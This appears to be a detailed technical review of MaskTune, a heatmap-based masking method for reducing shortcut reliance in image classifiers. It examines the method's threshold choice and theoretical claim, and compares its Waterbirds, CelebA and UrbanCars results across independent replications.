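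With PRISM's own guesses, overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 61.5%. Accuracy fell from 68.6% to 32.3% on the worst group with a mismatched background, and from 65.3% to 33.1% on the worst group with a mismatched object. Mertia and colleagues suggest that PRISM also removed information about the cars. That explanation is more likely than a trade between the two shortcuts, because all three scores fell.

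The paper's own method doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcuts. It looks for pairs of training images that show different types of car but have unusually similar CLIP features. Of the 986 pairs it selected, 94.8% shared a type of background, a type of object or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs showing different types of car. Nearly half shared both, so the similarities captured the two shortcuts together, unlike JTT's early mistakes. The method then learns a linear transformation of the features that moves these pairs apart. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.2%.

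## How does MaskTune work?

MaskTune, introduced by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, hides the parts of each training image that a trained network relies on most. It then trains the network a little further on the masked images, so that the network has to find other evidence for the same label. Group DRO, DFR and JTT instead change how much each training image counts. MaskTune doesn't require anyone to label groups or identify the shortcut.

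MaskTune hides the parts of an image that a network relies on, whether they belong to a shortcut, such as the grass in a picture of a cow, or to the cow itself, such as its head. The hope is that a network with a wider range of features will classify images more accurately when some of those features are missing, even if a few of them are spurious.

### The algorithm

MaskTune has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary training images.
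2. For each training image, compute a heatmap of the network's prediction.
3. Hide the pixels where the heatmap exceeds a threshold.
4. Fine-tune the network from step 1 on the masked images, with their original labels, for one epoch at a small learning rate.

For image xᵢ with heatmap Aᵢ and threshold τᵢ, the masked image is

$$\hat{x}_i = \mathbb{1}\big[A_i \le \tau_i\big] \odot x_i$$

The bracketed term is 1 where the heatmap is at or below the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel. This sets the hottest pixels to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

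Each heatmap shows how much each part of the image contributed to the class the network predicts, even when that class is wrong. This rarely matters, because a network that has fitted its training data predicts the right class for almost every training image.

MaskTune is fast because it computes the masks only once. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) timed several methods on Waterbirds, excluding the initial ERM training. MaskTune took 6.5 minutes, DFR took 4 and JTT took 58.

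### How xGradCAM makes the heatmap

MaskTune can use any kind of heatmap. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues chose xGradCAM because it is fast and gives relatively dense heatmaps. They credit it to the paper that introduced the older Grad-CAM, but xGradCAM comes from *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020).

A convolutional layer of a network produces many *feature maps*. Each one is a coarse grid that shows how strongly some pattern, such as a grassy texture, appears at each position in the image. Write F^k for feature map k, F^k_uv for its value at position (u, v), and S_c for the network's score for class c. xGradCAM gives each feature map the weight

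$$\alpha_k = \sum_{u,v} \frac{F^k_{uv}}{\sum_{u',v'} F^k_{u'v'}} \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F^k_{uv}}$$

The gradient on the right measures how much the class score would rise if the pattern were slightly stronger at that position. The fraction on the left makes positions count in proportion to how strongly the pattern already appears there. The heatmap adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

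$$A = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM uses a plain average of the gradients instead. Suppose a feature map has four positions, with values 3, 1, 0 and 0 and gradients 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, while xGradCAM gives it 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4, because the map's largest value is at the position with the largest gradient.

On a ResNet-50, however, the two methods give the same result at the last convolutional layer. The network averages each feature map from that layer over all positions before its final linear layer, so the gradient is the same at every position in a map, and a weighted average of the gradients equals a plain one. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* includes a proof of this for networks that end this way. If Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues took their ResNet-50 heatmaps from that layer, Grad-CAM would have given them the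 same masks.

The heatmaps are also coarse. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 outputs a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. A mask over a small cue can easily cover part of the object next to it.

### What the threshold hides

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues set the threshold separately for each image, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its heatmap. They tried μ, μ + σ, μ + 2σ and μ + 3σ. They also tried a mean over all training images, soft masks without a threshold, and hiding a fixed number of the pixels with the highest heatmap values. In general, μ + 2σ worked best. Thresholds of μ and μ + σ removed too much of the image, and μ + 3σ removed very little.

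A small made-up heatmap shows the difference. Suppose a carton fills the nine central cells of a 5 × 5 grid, and a watermark fills the two lowest cells on the left:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 8 & 4 & 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 16 & 8 & 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 12 & 4 & 3 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 4.

| Threshold | Value | Cells hidden | Watermark cells hidden | Carton cells hidden |
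|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 3 | 8 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 9 |
| μ + σ | 7 | 4 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 9 |
| μ + 2σ | 11 | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 9 |
| μ + 3σ | 15 | 1 of 25 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 9 |

Here a threshold of μ + 2σ hides exactly the watermark. The lowest threshold also hides nearly half of the carton, and the highest leaves half of the watermark visible, which may be enough for the network to keep using it.

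With the preferred threshold, μ + 2σ, MaskTune can also hide no more than a fifth of any image. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in statistics, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any set of numbers can lie k or more standard deviations above their mean. The limit is therefore half of the cells for μ + σ, a fifth for μ + 2σ and a tenth for μ + 3σ.

This matters for shortcuts that cover a large area. Suppose a heatmap has the same value h over a share f of the image and zero elsewhere. Its mean is fh and its standard deviation is h√(f(1 − f)), so the bright region exceeds μ + 2σ only if

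$$1 - f > 2\sqrt{f(1-f)}, \quad \text{which means} \quad f < \tfrac{1}{5}$$

If the heatmap were evenly bright across a background that fills two thirds of the image, MaskTune would hide none of that background. Real heatmaps are uneven, so MaskTune would hide the hottest patches but leave most of the background visible during fine-tuning.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the results. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treated it as MaskTune's only setting to tune. When a network had to sort coloured digits into even and odd, the threshold with the best average validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%, compared with a mean of 39.1% over all the thresholds they tried.

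### Why fine-tune for only one epoch?

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest fine-tuning at the last, lowest learning rate of the ERM training. With larger learning rates or more than one epoch, the network lost useful features learned from the full images. This can happen because masking removes the parts of each image that the network relied on most, which may include parts of the object.

The additive model from the Whac-A-Mole analysis helps to explain what the fine-tuning does. Take a linear classifier with a core feature of strength 1 and a shortcut of strength 4. When both match the label, the margin is M = 5. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient that strengthens each visible cue has size

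$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{M}}$$

which is about 0.007 for M = 5. The classifier already gets the image right, so it learns almost nothing more from it. Hiding the shortcut lowers the margin to 1 and raises the gradient to about 0.27, so the core feature now grows 40 times as fast.

However, the shortcut keeps its strength of 4, because its input is zero in the masked images and so its weight gets no gradient. To correctly classify images where the shortcut is misleading, the classifier needs a core strength above 4, but the gradient for the core weight shrinks to about 0.02 as the core strength nears 4. A linear classifier would need many small steps to get there, and MaskTune fine-tunes for only one epoch. In a deep network, the cues share weights, so fine-tuning can also change how strongly the network responds to the shortcut, but MaskTune doesn't guarantee a weaker response.

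Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also use the original and fine-tuned networks together for *selective classification*, in which a classifier may decline to answer. They multiply the two networks' probabilities for a class and accept the prediction only if the product exceeds a cutoff. They choose the cutoff on validation images so that the classifier answers for the desired share of images.

### The coloured-square test

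Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested whether it matters where the masks fall using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which they split into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. In the training set, they put a small blue square in the top left corner of 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones. They used two test sets, one with no squares and one with a square on every high digit but no low ones. A classifier that used only the square would get every image in the second set wrong.

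As a control, they hid a randomly placed window in each training image, from 2 × 2 pixels up to half the width of the image.

| Masking | Test images without squares | Test images with squares on the high digits |
|---|---|---|
| Random window | 91.0% | 59.1% |
| MaskTune | 98.5% | 98.3% |

With MaskTune, the misleading squares made almost no difference. Heatmaps from Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues are bright on the square before fine-tuning and spread over more of the image afterwards. Extra training on damaged images cannot explain this result, because the control also had that training.

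But masking a random window is a weak control when the cue is a square in the corner. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide. If the window has to fit inside the image, even the largest one has 225 possible positions, and only one of them covers the corner pixel. The control shows that aimed masks work better than masks that usually miss the square, but it doesn't test how accurately the masks have to be aimed.

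The test is also easy for MaskTune. The square is small, bright and well away from the digit, and setting it to zero probably leaves little trace because the background is already black.

A mask leaves a visible hole in a photograph, and a classifier can use that hole as a cue. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) gives an extreme example with five kinds of digits and four solid rectangles added to each image. A system that learned its own masks often hid the digits and showed only some of the rectangles. The classifier still reached about 99% accuracy on the masked images, because the choice of rectangles revealed the digit. When the researchers added random patches to the masks, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits.

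MaskTune does not train its masks to carry information, so the effect should be weaker. But its heatmaps depend on the predicted class. If MaskTune hides a watermark in the lower left of most cartons, the network may learn during fine-tuning to predict "carton" from a hole there. This would not help on test images, which have no holes.

### What Proposition 1 proves

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give a short theoretical argument that masking leads to a more complex model. Let C(m) measure the complexity of a model m, and assume that training always finds the simplest model with zero loss on the training data:

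$$m_{\text{initial}} = \arg\min_{m}\ C(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(m) = 0$$

Proposition 1 then states that if the final model also has zero loss on the training data,

$$C(m_{\text{final}}) \ge C(m_{\text{initial}})$$

Training selected the initial model because no simpler model fits the data. The final model also fits the data, so it cannot be simpler than the initial one.

This is correct, but it follows from the assumption alone and doesn't depend on masking. The same inequality holds for any model that fits the training data, including one that has memorised every image. It also holds if fine-tuning changes nothing, since the two complexities are then equal.

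Greater complexity also doesn't mean that the model now uses the core feature. Suppose three rules each fit every training image of a carton: one uses the watermark (complexity 1), one uses a wooden pallet under the carton (complexity 2), and one uses the carton's shape (complexity 5). If MaskTune hides the watermark, the simplest remaining rule uses the pallet. The final model is more complex, as Proposition 1 requires, but it still relies on a shortcut. Repeating the masking might eventually leave only the shape, but it might also hide the shape before the pallet.

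The assumptions are also far from what MaskTune does in practice. It fine-tunes for one epoch at a small learning rate, which does not search for the simplest model that fits the masked images and may not bring the loss to zero. The initial model also has to fit the exceptions. If 5% of the cartons have no watermark, the watermark rule does not have zero loss, so the simplest model that fits perfectly must already use something besides the watermark.

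### When should it help, and when should it harm?

Whether MaskTune helps depends mainly on what the masks cover. In the linear example, hiding the shortcut strengthened the core feature, but masking can also have the opposite effect. A classifier with a core strength of 3 and a shortcut strength of 2 is right even when the shortcut is misleading, because its margin is 3 − 2 = 1. Its heatmap is brightest on the object, so MaskTune hides the object, and fine-tuning strengthens the shortcut. Once the shortcut's strength passes 3, the classifier starts to misclassify images with a misleading shortcut.

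| What the mask covers | What stays visible | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| A small shortcut away from the object | The object | Less reliance on the shortcut |
| The hottest patches of a large background | The object and most of the background | Little change |
| One part of the object | Other parts of the object and the shortcut | Depends on which is easier to learn |
| Most of the object | The shortcut | More reliance on the shortcut |
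| Both the object and the shortcut | Little that predicts the label | Loss of useful features, or reliance on holes and accidental details |

Some evidence suggests that heatmaps fall on shortcuts. In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) trained an ERM network to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where hair colour correlates with gender. They measured how much the brightest part of each Grad-CAM heatmap overlapped with the hair and with the face. On images that broke the correlation, this part overlapped more with the face.

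MaskTune should therefore help on CelebA, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 47.2% for ERM. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues got 79.4% in their own run, but they balanced the two hair colours. Some of that gain could come from the balancing, because blond men are the worst group and blond hair is the rarer class. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a smaller network and 15% of the training images, and chose the threshold without group labels. In their test, worst-group accuracy rose only from 34.8% to 37.0%.

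Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues dispute the idea that ERM heatmaps usually fall on shortcuts. They argue that a network concentrates on whichever part of the image makes the label easier to predict across the whole dataset, and that in most realistic datasets this is the object. On Waterbirds, pixels on the bird had a higher average xGradCAM score than background pixels. On Dominoes, where each image joins a picture of a car or truck to a handwritten zero or one that matches the vehicle 90% of the time, the digit scored higher than the vehicle.

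Their own correction method gives a second test. It uses the heatmap to split each training image into a bright part and a dark part, treats one part as the object, and combines it with the other part of an image from a different class. If it chooses the wrong part, the new images have the wrong labels and accuracy should fall sharply. The table shows worst-group accuracy on validation images for both choices of object part.

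| Dataset | Bright part treated as the object | Dark part treated as the object |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 79% | 45% |
| CelebA | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| Dominoes | 19.6% | 89.2% |

The heatmaps clearly highlight mainly the object on Waterbirds and MetaShift, and mainly the shortcut on Dominoes. On CelebA, the choice hardly matters. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues suggest that the CelebA heatmaps miss some of the hair, which fits reasonably well with the overlap that Marani and colleagues measured.

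Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues found that MaskTune lowered worst-group accuracy on Dominoes from 72.8% with ERM to 65.8%, and raised it on MetaShift from 61.3% to 66.3%. The MetaShift gain is uncertain because the results had a spread of 6.3 points. If the heatmap's position alone determined MaskTune's effect, it would have helped on Dominoes and harmed on MetaShift. MaskTune's developers also report a gain on corrected Waterbirds.

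Several things could explain the mismatch. MaskTune hides only the hottest cells of the heatmap, while the average score covers a whole region, so a background with a low average can still contain a few very hot cells. On Dominoes, the digit fills half of the image, so a mask limited to a fifth of the image may leave enough of a zero or a one to recognise. The position of the heatmap is therefore a useful warning sign, but it predicts MaskTune's effect poorly.

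Hiding part of the object can also be harmless if the rest is still recognisable. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues ran MaskTune on ImageNet with no particular shortcut in mind, and overall accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%. They point to large gains on single classes, such as "projectile, missile", which rose from 25% to 80%. But ImageNet also has a separate "missile" class, so part of that gain may come from the network switching between two labels for the same thing. The four classes they name gained 129 points in total, so for overall accuracy to fall by 0.7 points, the other 996 must have lost about 0.8 points each on average.

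The losses were larger when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the bird species in CUB, a task without a known shortcut. Average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 70.1%. Related species often differ only in small details, which a mask over the most informative part of the bird may hide.

The same researchers also tested shortcuts that a mask cannot easily separate from the object. One dataset linked digits to colours, as Nam and colleagues had done. Hiding the coloured pixels also hides the digit's shape, and worst-group accuracy was 13.9% with MaskTune, compared with 47.0% with ERM. The "price of unawareness", which is the accuracy at the best threshold divided by the accuracy at the chosen one, was 1.95. Even the best threshold would therefore have reached only about 27%.

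On BAR, a collection of action photographs in which each action has a typical scene, worst-class accuracy fell from 29.6% with ERM to 17.6% with MaskTune. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute both losses to masks that removed relevant features. The choice of threshold may be an equally important cause on BAR, because a price of unawareness of 2.39 suggests that another threshold reached roughly 42%, which is higher than ERM's score. Their explanation is also hard to square with the even-and-odd task, where the colours lie on the digits too, yet MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 72.8%. The size of that gain is uncertain because ERM's score varied by almost 14 points between runs.

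The prediction of little change seems to hold better for large backgrounds. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested MaskTune on the Background Challenge, which pastes objects from ImageNet photographs onto other backgrounds. MaskTune raised accuracy from the baseline's 89.8% to 91.1% when the background came from the same class as the object, and from 75.6% to 78.6% when it came from a random class. Switching from same-class to random-class backgrounds still lowered MaskTune's accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 14.2 for the baseline.

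Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues say that MaskTune may not correct at all for a shortcut spread faintly over every pixel. For example, a medical scanner or camera might add an almost invisible tint to its images. If one hospital uses that device and treats most of the severe cases, the tint predicts the diagnosis. Because the tint is spread evenly, it remains in the visible pixels after MaskTune hides up to a fifth of the image.

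## Did MaskTune's Waterbirds result hold up when others tested it?

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested MaskTune on a corrected version of Waterbirds, without the mislabelled species or the images with extra birds. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 and also ran ERM and Group DRO on the same images.

| Method | Group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.3% ± 3.1 | 94.4% ± 0.7 |
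| MaskTune | None | 86.4% ± 1.9 | 93.0% ± 0.7 |
| ERM | None | 80.8% ± 1.3 | 94.0% ± 0.2 |

MaskTune's worst-group accuracy was 5.6 points higher than ERM's, which closed about two thirds of the gap to Group DRO, and its average accuracy was one point lower than ERM's. If the spreads come from three runs, as they do in the paper's selective classification experiments, the 5.6-point gain has a standard error of about 1.3 points and is probably real. The remaining 2.9-point difference between MaskTune and Group DRO has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so these runs don't show which of the two is better.

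The gain was much larger on the CelebA faces, where MaskTune reached 78.0%, with a spread of 1.2 points, against 47.2% for ERM. Without group labels for validation, JTT got 40.6% and DivDis, which trains several classifiers that disagree with each other, got 55.0%. But the CelebA table credits the ERM score to Sagawa and colleagues, so some of the 30.8-point gain may come from differences in training. The Waterbirds comparison is better controlled because the same researchers trained both models.

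### A test on ordinary Waterbirds

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran the clearest independent test. They adapted MaskTune's published code and followed its main recommendations, generating heatmaps with xGradCAM and fine-tuning for one epoch at ERM's final learning rate. But they used ordinary Waterbirds and a ResNet-18, a smaller, 18-layer network. They tried seven masking thresholds, from the heatmap's mean μ to μ + 3σ in steps of half a standard deviation, and kept the one with the best average validation accuracy over three runs.

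They also reweighted the validation images to match the training set's proportions, so the balanced validation set gave no method any hidden help.

MaskTune had the lowest worst-group accuracy in the comparison, 35.7% with a spread of 1.8 points. ERM scored 44.9%, JTT 44.5% and LfF 51.1%. But MaskTune had the highest average accuracy, 98.2% compared with 97.7% for ERM.

Those two results are consistent, because waterbirds on land have so little weight in the reweighted average that MaskTune's gains on the other groups more than offset its losses on this one.

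### What the choice of threshold cost

The selected threshold was μ, the lowest of the seven and well below the μ + 2σ that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues recommend.

Thresholds of μ (the heatmap's mean) and μ + 2σ (two standard deviations above it) can give opposite results. If a heatmap is evenly bright over one region and zero elsewhere, its mean is below the region's brightness, so a threshold of μ hides the whole region whatever its size. A threshold of μ + 2σ hides none of it once the region covers a fifth of the image. A bird that fills 30% of the picture and is evenly bright in the heatmap would be completely hidden at μ and completely visible at μ + 2σ.

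Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues report that heatmaps on Waterbirds are brighter on the bird than on the background. Masking at μ would therefore hide most of the bird in many images and leave the scenery, and fine-tuning would teach the network to rely on the scenery even more. That would lower accuracy on mismatched birds and raise it on matched ones, which is consistent with the scores. Another possible explanation for the gains on the common groups is the extra epoch of training.

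The price of unawareness is the best setting's worst-group accuracy divided by the selected setting's. MaskTune's was 1.53 and its selected threshold scored 35.7%, so its best threshold must have reached roughly 1.53 × 35.7 ≈ 54%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each method. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also report the average over all settings, which is what someone could expect from picking one at random.

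| Method | Settings tried | Selected by average accuracy | Average over settings | Best setting (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8 | 44.9% | 27.2% | 46% |
| MaskTune | 7 | 35.7% | 46.8% | 54% |
| JTT | 25 | 44.5% | 49.6% | 60% |
| LfF | 7 | 51.1% | 51.7% | 68% |
| TAB | 1 | 55.9% | 55.9% | 56% |

A threshold chosen at random would have scored 11 points higher, on average, than the one the researchers selected. If that average covers all seven thresholds, the six they didn't select averaged 48.6%, almost four points above the selected ERM model. With its best threshold, MaskTune would have scored about eight points higher than ERM with its best setting.

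So the score of 35.7% shows that someone who has no group labels and searches over thresholds in the ordinary way can end up with a worse model than the one they started with. It does not show that MaskTune makes networks worse on Waterbirds. The risk is serious for a method whose main attraction is that it needs no group labels. Using μ + 2σ without searching would have avoided this particular mistake.

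It is less clear how to justify the μ + 2σ threshold without group labels. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that it "works better in general", but don't say which measure they used to compare thresholds or which threshold they used for Waterbirds. If they compared worst-group accuracies, their advice depends partly on group labels.

The best-setting column also favours JTT, which had 25 combinations of settings to choose from. The whole comparison suits TAB, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues developed. TAB groups training images by how their loss changed during training and repeats the images in the smaller groups. It has no settings of its own, so a bad choice of settings can't lower its score. Even so, MaskTune at its best threshold does no better than TAB and clearly worse than JTT and LfF at their best settings.

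### Why are the two scores 51 points apart?

| | Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Corrected Waterbirds | Ordinary Waterbirds |
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Threshold | μ + 2σ recommended, none given for Waterbirds | μ |
| Selection rule | No group labels, otherwise not described | Average validation accuracy, reweighted |
| End of ERM training | Not given for Waterbirds | Early stopping on validation accuracy |
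| ERM | 80.8% | 44.9% |
| MaskTune | 86.4% | 35.7% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 68.5% |

MaskTune's scores in the two studies differ by 50.7 points, but ERM's also differ by 35.9, so only about 15 points of the gap are specific to MaskTune. The threshold can account for all of those. With the best threshold, MaskTune's advantage over ERM in the second study would be about eight points, slightly more than the 5.6 points in the original.

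That comparison favors MaskTune, because a weak baseline leaves more errors to remove. In the original study, MaskTune removed 29% of ERM's errors on the worst group. In the second study, even the best threshold would have removed only about 15%.

The corrected test labels explain very little of the gap. Even if the network was marked wrong on all of the roughly 44 mislabelled birds in the worst group, removing them would raise its score only from 35.7% to 38%. Training on cleaner images and removing test images with a second bird may also have helped, but their combined effect would have to be implausibly large to close the gap.

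Early stopping is a more plausible explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues stopped training when average validation accuracy had not improved by more than 0.1 points in five epochs. That rule can end training too early on Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues' ERM scores also depended heavily on training length.

The stopping rule may also have affected MaskTune through the learning rate. The researchers cut the learning rate only after the training loss had stalled for ten epochs, so some runs probably stopped before any cut. In those runs, MaskTune would have fine-tuned at the full initial rate of 0.001 instead of the small rate its developers recommend. The fine-tuning was short in any case, since one epoch on Waterbirds is only 35 weight updates at 137 images per batch.

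The smaller network may also matter, but it does not fully explain the low Waterbirds scores. The same ResNet-18 reached 85.7% on CelebA with Group DRO, close to what larger networks get. On Waterbirds, Group DRO reached only 68.5%, even though Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave it group labels and chose its settings by worst-group validation accuracy. Something in the Waterbirds training seems to have lowered every method's accuracy.

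Differences of this size are not unusual when researchers retrain the models. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares its ResNet-50 results with published worst-group accuracies and finds large gaps. In its experiments, ERM's scores range from 20% to 84%. The researchers refitted only the last layer, on features from a deliberately simple training set-up, and tested on a pooled set of images, so these are not direct replications.

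The selection rule matters for other methods too. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) compares tuning by average accuracy with tuning by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, and every method in the comparison improved as more group labels became available for tuning. On ordinary Waterbirds, a table by Chakraborty and colleagues lists JTT at 86.7% with validation group labels and 62.5% without them, and LfF at 78.0% and 44.1%. MaskTune's loss of roughly 19 points because of its threshold doesn't look exceptional beside those losses of 24 and 34 points.

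### CelebA is harder to explain away

On CelebA, the choice of threshold can't explain why the two studies disagree. The threshold with the best average validation accuracy was μ + 2.5σ, which hides less of the image than the recommended one. With it, MaskTune scored only 37.0%, just above ERM's 34.8%. Its price of unawareness was 1.07, so even the best of the seven thresholds would have reached only about 40%, far below the original 78.0%.

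Corrected labels can't explain the difference on CelebA either, since both studies used the usual labels. The ERM baselines are much closer this time, at 47.2% in the original table and 34.8% in the later test. They differ by 12 points while the MaskTune scores differ by 41, so most of the disagreement is about how much MaskTune itself adds.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained on 15% of the CelebA images, which left them with about 200 blond men instead of 1,387. That makes the task harder, but Group DRO reached 85.7% after training on the same reduced set. The images evidently contained enough information to train a much better classifier than MaskTune's fine-tuning produced.

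The average accuracies suggest that fine-tuning changed the network much more in the original study than in the later test. MaskTune's average was 91.3% in the original study, more than four points below ERM's 95.6%. In the later test it was 95.3%, almost the same as ERM's 95.5%. A search by average accuracy would have rejected a model like the original one, but that can't fully explain the different results, because the price of unawareness is calculated from rejected models too, and none of them came close to 78%.

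Class balancing is one possible cause, since Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues balanced the two hair colours in the run where MaskTune scored 79.4%. But this is a guess, because the MaskTune paper doesn't mention balancing. Running MaskTune on the full dataset with and without balancing would test it.

### How the 86.4% ended up beside other scores

Chakraborty and colleagues compare their method, ExMap, with earlier ones in a table of Waterbirds results. They trained some of the baselines themselves and took the other results, including MaskTune's, from earlier publications. MaskTune's worst-group accuracy of 86.4% and average accuracy of 93.0% are the same as in the MaskTune paper. Neither the table nor its caption marks the MaskTune score as coming from corrected Waterbirds.

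The scores around it come from the ordinary dataset. Group DRO, for example, has a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% and an average of 93.5%, the same two figures that Liu and colleagues list for ordinary Waterbirds. A reader who compares the rows gets a distorted picture of MaskTune:

| MaskTune compared with | Original study, corrected Waterbirds | ExMap table, mixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, worst group | +5.6 points | +9.6 points |
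| ERM, average | −1.0 points | −5.1 points |
| Group DRO, worst group | −2.9 points | −5.0 points |

In the mixed table, MaskTune seems to raise worst-group accuracy more, and lower average accuracy far more, than it did when compared with an ERM model trained on the same images. The averages may differ partly because the groups were weighted differently.

MaskTune's 86.4% would correspond to roughly 80.5% to 87.4% on ordinary Waterbirds, where 44 of the 642 birds in the worst group are landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds. The score represents about 517 correct answers on the other 598 birds. If the network called all 44 mislabelled birds landbirds, those answers would be marked wrong and it would score 517 out of 642, or 80.5%. If it had learned to repeat every label error, it would score 561 out of 642, or 87.4%. This estimate ignores the images with extra birds and the effect of training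 on wrong labels.

The best direct evidence comes from Jo and colleagues, whose Group DRO score rose from 90.6% to 94.1% when they corrected only the labels. If label correction helped MaskTune by a similar amount, it would score about 83% on the ordinary dataset. That is close to the 81.0% listed for DivDis in the ExMap table and clearly below JTT's 86.7% with validation labels, although the table makes MaskTune and JTT look tied. ExMap scores 92.5%, so mixing dataset versions in the table probably makes its lead over MaskTune look smaller than it is.

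Some average accuracies in the table were probably also copied, in this case from one row to another. JTT's average is 93.3% both with and without validation group labels, although its worst-group accuracy drops by 24 points without them. LfF's average is also the same in both rows. Selecting a model without group labels would normally lead to a different model with a different average. The CelebA table in the MaskTune paper has the same pattern.

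The versions of Waterbirds described as "corrected" also differ from one another. Jo and colleagues kept the images with extra birds. Alavi made another version that adds a second shortcut and matches species names as whole words. He confirms that the original script's search for "tern" also matched "Western". His version has 2,483 waterbird photographs, or 21.1% of all the birds, while the original script would label about 23% as waterbirds. MaskTune's 86.4% applies only to the version its developers released.

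### Other MaskTune runs

*TExplain* (2023) includes MaskTune as a baseline on Waterbirds, using a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. MaskTune's worst-group accuracy was 95.2% ± 5.3, compared with 89.8% ± 8.1 for ERM and 91.7% ± 2.5 for random masks. The gain over ERM is about the same as in the original study, but the spreads for MaskTune and ERM are at least about as large as that gain, and random masks produced roughly a third of it. A score above 95% would also be surprising on ordinary Waterbirds, given its label errors. Either *TExplain* used the corrected images or the network had learned some of the wrong labels.

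Most of the more recent comparisons have not tested MaskTune. *NeuronTune* (2025) retrains the last layer while switching off features that contribute to mistakes. Its Waterbirds table groups together the methods that use no group labels, with scores from 71.4% to 92.5%, but does not include MaskTune. Jo and colleagues cite MaskTune as the source of the label corrections but do not run it. *SAGE* (2026) takes its baseline scores from the original publications, so its table adds no new evidence about the older methods.

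No one seems to have independently run MaskTune on corrected Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, the experiment behind the 86.4%. It would take little compute, since Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues needed only 6.5 minutes for MaskTune once they had an ERM model. Fixing the threshold at μ + 2σ beforehand and repeating the run on the uncorrected dataset would separate the effect of the method from that of the corrected labels.

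## Does hiding or replacing image regions work when there are two shortcuts?

Li and colleagues left MaskTune out of their UrbanCars comparison, and nobody seems to have published a MaskTune score on the dataset since. *Sebra* (2025), *MAVias* (2024) and *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* all compare methods on UrbanCars without it. Chakraborty and colleagues report MaskTune results for Waterbirds and CelebA but not for UrbanCars. The closest evidence is a test on handwritten digits by MaskTune's developers.

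### Masking more than once

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues added two coloured patches to MNIST digits as separate shortcuts and ran MaskTune for up to three rounds. Each round hides the areas that the network currently relies on and fine-tunes the network again. The accumulative version adds the new masks to the earlier ones, while the non-accumulative version puts only the newest masks on the original images.

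| Rounds | Accumulative: misleading patches | Accumulative: ordinary digits | Non-accumulative: misleading patches | Non-accumulative: ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | 59.9% | 28.1% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.6% | 30.7% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 24.9% | 58.8% |

ERM scored 18.6% on the misleading patches, so one round of MaskTune helped only a little. The two versions are identical in the first round, so the difference between 24.7% and 28.1% is variation between runs.

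The likely explanation is that the first round hides one patch and the network switches to the other. In the non-accumulative version, the second round hides that other patch but uncovers the first, so the network can switch back, which is the Whac-A-Mole problem again. The accumulative version hides both patches and leaves only the digit to learn from.

UrbanCars would be harder for MaskTune. With the recommended threshold, each round hides at most a fifth of the image, while the background fills at least 11/16 of it. Hiding the whole background would take at least four rounds, even if no mask covered any of the car. The object beside the car covers at most a sixteenth of the image, so one round could hide it. MaskTune might hide the object and leave most of the background, but this is a guess based on areas alone.

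It is also unclear when to stop masking. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest watching training accuracy and stopping once the network can no longer fit the masked images, because no useful features are left. By then, the masks may have covered much of the car. A large network might also keep fitting the images by memorising them.

*When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) did test a different masking method on UrbanCars. The method hides some of the patches into which a compressed version of CLIP divides an image. Masking helped on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, but worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was only 38.4% with the default settings and 45.6% with better ones. It made results worse on CelebA and on ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs for testing reliance on backgrounds.

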